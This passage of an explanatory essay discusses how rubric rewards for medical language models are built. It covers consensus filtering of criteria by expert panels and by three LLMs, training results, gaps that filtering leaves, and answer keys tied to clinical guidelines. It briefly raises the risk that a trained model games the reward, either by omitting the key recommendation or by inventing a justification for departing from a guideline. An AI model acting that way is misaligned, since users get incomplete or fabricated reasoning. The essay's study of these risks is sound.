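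Eight health researchers or engineers and one physician developed RubricsTree by reviewing about 4,000 questions from users of a personal health assistant. Their agreement is useful evidence that the criteria are clear and relevant, but nine people, only one of them a physician, can't show what the medical profession agrees on. A second panel of six, again with one physician, agreed closely with the automatic scores (kappa 0.787). Zhang and colleagues describe the two panels as "mostly disjoint", which implies some overlap.

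The hierarchy also sets the weights. Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it, down to the individual criteria. If a branch has two criteria, each receives half of its weight, and if it has ten, each receives a tenth. The panel doesn't have to agree on a number of points for each item, but it still affects the weights when it decides how finely to divide a topic.

After training, the test scores of three Qwen models were between 40% and 67% higher than their starting levels, with the largest relative gain in the smallest model. The reward was therefore useful for training, but these results don't show that consensus was responsible, because each model was compared with its own untrained version and not with a model trained on disputed criteria.

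### Agreement among three language models

Zhu and colleagues applied a stricter filter to criteria written by language models. For each question, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 independently proposed 20 to 30 criteria. A fourth model removed faulty ones and grouped those that made the same point. They kept a criterion only if all three models had proposed it, with a limit of ten per question. The 5,166 questions had an average of 9.5 such criteria, plus two general checks on factual correctness and appropriateness.

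Two medical experts compared a sample of these criteria with criteria from single models, without knowing which were which. They judged 99.3% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, against about 86% of the others. They found almost no medical errors in either group, so the filter mainly helped by removing points that would not have improved an answer much.

Zhu and colleagues trained the same small model with each set of criteria. HealthBench-Hard contains difficult HealthBench conversations, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions:

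| Training criteria and method | HealthBench-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 6.30 | 87.25 |
| GPT-5 Mini's criteria | 26.02 | 82.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's criteria | 23.56 | 82.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's criteria | 23.99 | 80.59 |
| Criteria that all three proposed | 32.71 | 45.29 |
| The same, with points off for errors | 36.40 | 44.36 |
| The same, with a judge to break ties | 38.98 | 74.68 |

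The agreed criteria produced a clear gain on HealthBench-Hard. But the average across all six medical tests was 49.26, barely above the 48.93 for Gemini's criteria alone. The score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, fell from 76.40 before training to 64.80. With any single model's criteria, it was at least 71.60.

The large drop on IFEval is harder to explain. The three models might agree readily on medical facts but less often on what a particular user asked for, such as a word limit, in which case the filter would remove those requests from the reward. The drop could also be due to chance, because Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once. The tie-breaking judge restored 30 points, a surprisingly large effect given that it affected just 90 of 15,456 groups of responses. The recovery was already visible at earlier checkpoints, so it wasn't a fluke of the final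 measurement, but all the checkpoints came from the same training run. A larger model trained once with the complete method lost nothing on IFEval.

Agreement among the three models is not evidence of consensus among doctors. Language models are trained on overlapping text, so they may all repeat the view that appears most often in it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the three models may share an error. The models may equally share a bias toward one school of thought, and the filter would then pass that school's criteria as though everyone accepted them.

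Requiring all three models to agree can also exclude valid but uncommon points. If each model independently has a 60% chance of proposing a point, all three will propose it only 22% of the time, compared with 73% if each has a 90% chance. Accepting points proposed by at least two models would raise the 22% to 65%, but would also admit more weak criteria. Zhu and colleagues recognise that their rule can exclude useful criteria that only one or two models proposed.

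### What a filter leaves untrained

A filter prevents the reward from favouring one school, but it does so by removing the contested choice from the reward altogether. In the ear-infection case, both doctors would keep the criteria on pain relief, warning signs, allergies and aspirin, which offer 13 points in all. The scores would then be:

| Response | First doctor's rubric | Criteria both doctors share |
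|---|---|---|
| A: antibiotic today | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| B: wait before any antibiotic | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Everything else, with no mention of antibiotics | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Response B no longer loses points for advising the parents to wait, and it leads A only because it asks about allergies. But a response can also earn full marks without saying whether the child needs an antibiotic, which is probably what the parents most wanted to know. Even slight pressure toward shorter answers could teach the model to leave that out.

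If the model does answer, the filtered reward, like a key that accepts both answers, does not train it to recommend either plan more often. That may be harmless if both plans are equally good, but the model might also describe its usual plan as the only sensible one, and no remaining criterion would penalise this.

Both doctors could accept a criterion that rewards explaining both plans, so the developer can add one to fill the gap. Somebody has to propose it, because an automatic filter won't produce it. Doctors who each defend a different plan may not think of it until they see each other's rubrics.

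A filter that drops whole tasks causes a larger gap. In the French stroke study, it could remove more than a third of the patients and leave mostly easier decisions to train on. If the developer applied the same filter to the test, the score wouldn't measure how well the model handled the hard ones.

### Answer keys based on guidelines

Published guidelines can settle a contested criterion that would otherwise be dropped. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion rather than stronger clinical evidence. They think this could build regional biases and individual doctors' habits into the scores, and that the effects would be worst in poorer countries, where HealthBench gives local diseases little coverage and local guidelines may differ.

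One proposal would link each criterion to a particular version of a clinical guideline. Points would depend on the strength of the evidence under GRADE, a widely used rating system for medical evidence. The scoring would also allow exceptions when the context calls for them, and would eventually take account of how patients fared. *GAPS* (2025) carries out part of this idea by generating rubrics automatically from guidelines. It objects that *HealthBench* weights its criteria without explaining why one criterion matters more than another.

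Guidelines can reveal bad habits, like those of the New York hospital doctors, that a vote would miss because most colleagues share them. They can also reveal errors in a rubric. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model-written rubric for preventing strokes required patients to take warfarin and a newer blood thinner together while switching between them. American guidelines recommend switching directly in most such cases, and the benchmark's original rubric deducted eight points from a response that said otherwise.

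The same example shows why a key has to name the exact guideline. The user asked about "updated 2022" American stroke guidelines, but the one doctors cite most often dates from 2021, and a relevant guideline on irregular heartbeat came out in 2023. A grader that accepted the user's date without checking might look for a document that doesn't exist or apply the wrong one.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a record that would prevent much of this confusion. It links each medical criterion to the exact passage that supports it and lists the document's version and, where relevant, the patients, region and thresholds it covers. When a guideline changes, the benchmark's developers can find and recheck every affected criterion.

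The usual reply to proposals like Mutisya's is that guidelines conflict and leave gaps. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) gives some idea of the gaps in a related dataset, HealthBench Professional. With the help of a language model, its researchers compared 985 clinical criteria with guidelines:

| Result of the comparison | Criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
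| The guideline doesn't cover it | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline itself reports no consensus or a gap in the evidence | 9 | 0.9% |

In this dataset, at least, most of the experts' criteria already matched a guideline. Replacing the experts' judgment with guidelines would probably correct a few criteria and leave somewhat more without support. The sizes of the small categories are uncertain, because the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3%, about the same as the share of criteria that guidelines contradicted.

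Even the 89.4% doesn't show that the profession agrees on those criteria, because a criterion supported by one country's guideline could still conflict with another's. If one country advises immediate antibiotics for a mild ear infection and another advises waiting, rubrics from doctors following either guideline could pass this test. Naming the guideline in the prompt, as in a key with several stated premises, would resolve the conflict for users who have to follow that guideline, but other users still wouldn't know which country was right.

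Guidelines often depend on panels too, particularly where trials are missing. The evidence-traceable benchmark places professional consensus statements in its second tier, below evidence-based guidelines and above textbooks, but its developers say they haven't validated this ranking. Any deference or imbalance that affected a panel's consensus statement also affects an answer key that cites it.

Fitch and colleagues would let a doctor depart from a panel's recommendation if the doctor gives a reason, such as a hospital's limited experience with a procedure. A rubric could do the same. Suppose the guideline advises waiting before giving an antibiotic, but the prompt says that the family lives six hours from a clinic. A response that recommends the antibiotic because of the distance should earn full marks, while one that ignores the guideline without explanation should lose some. The grader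 would have to check that the reason appears in the prompt, because a model could otherwise learn to invent one.
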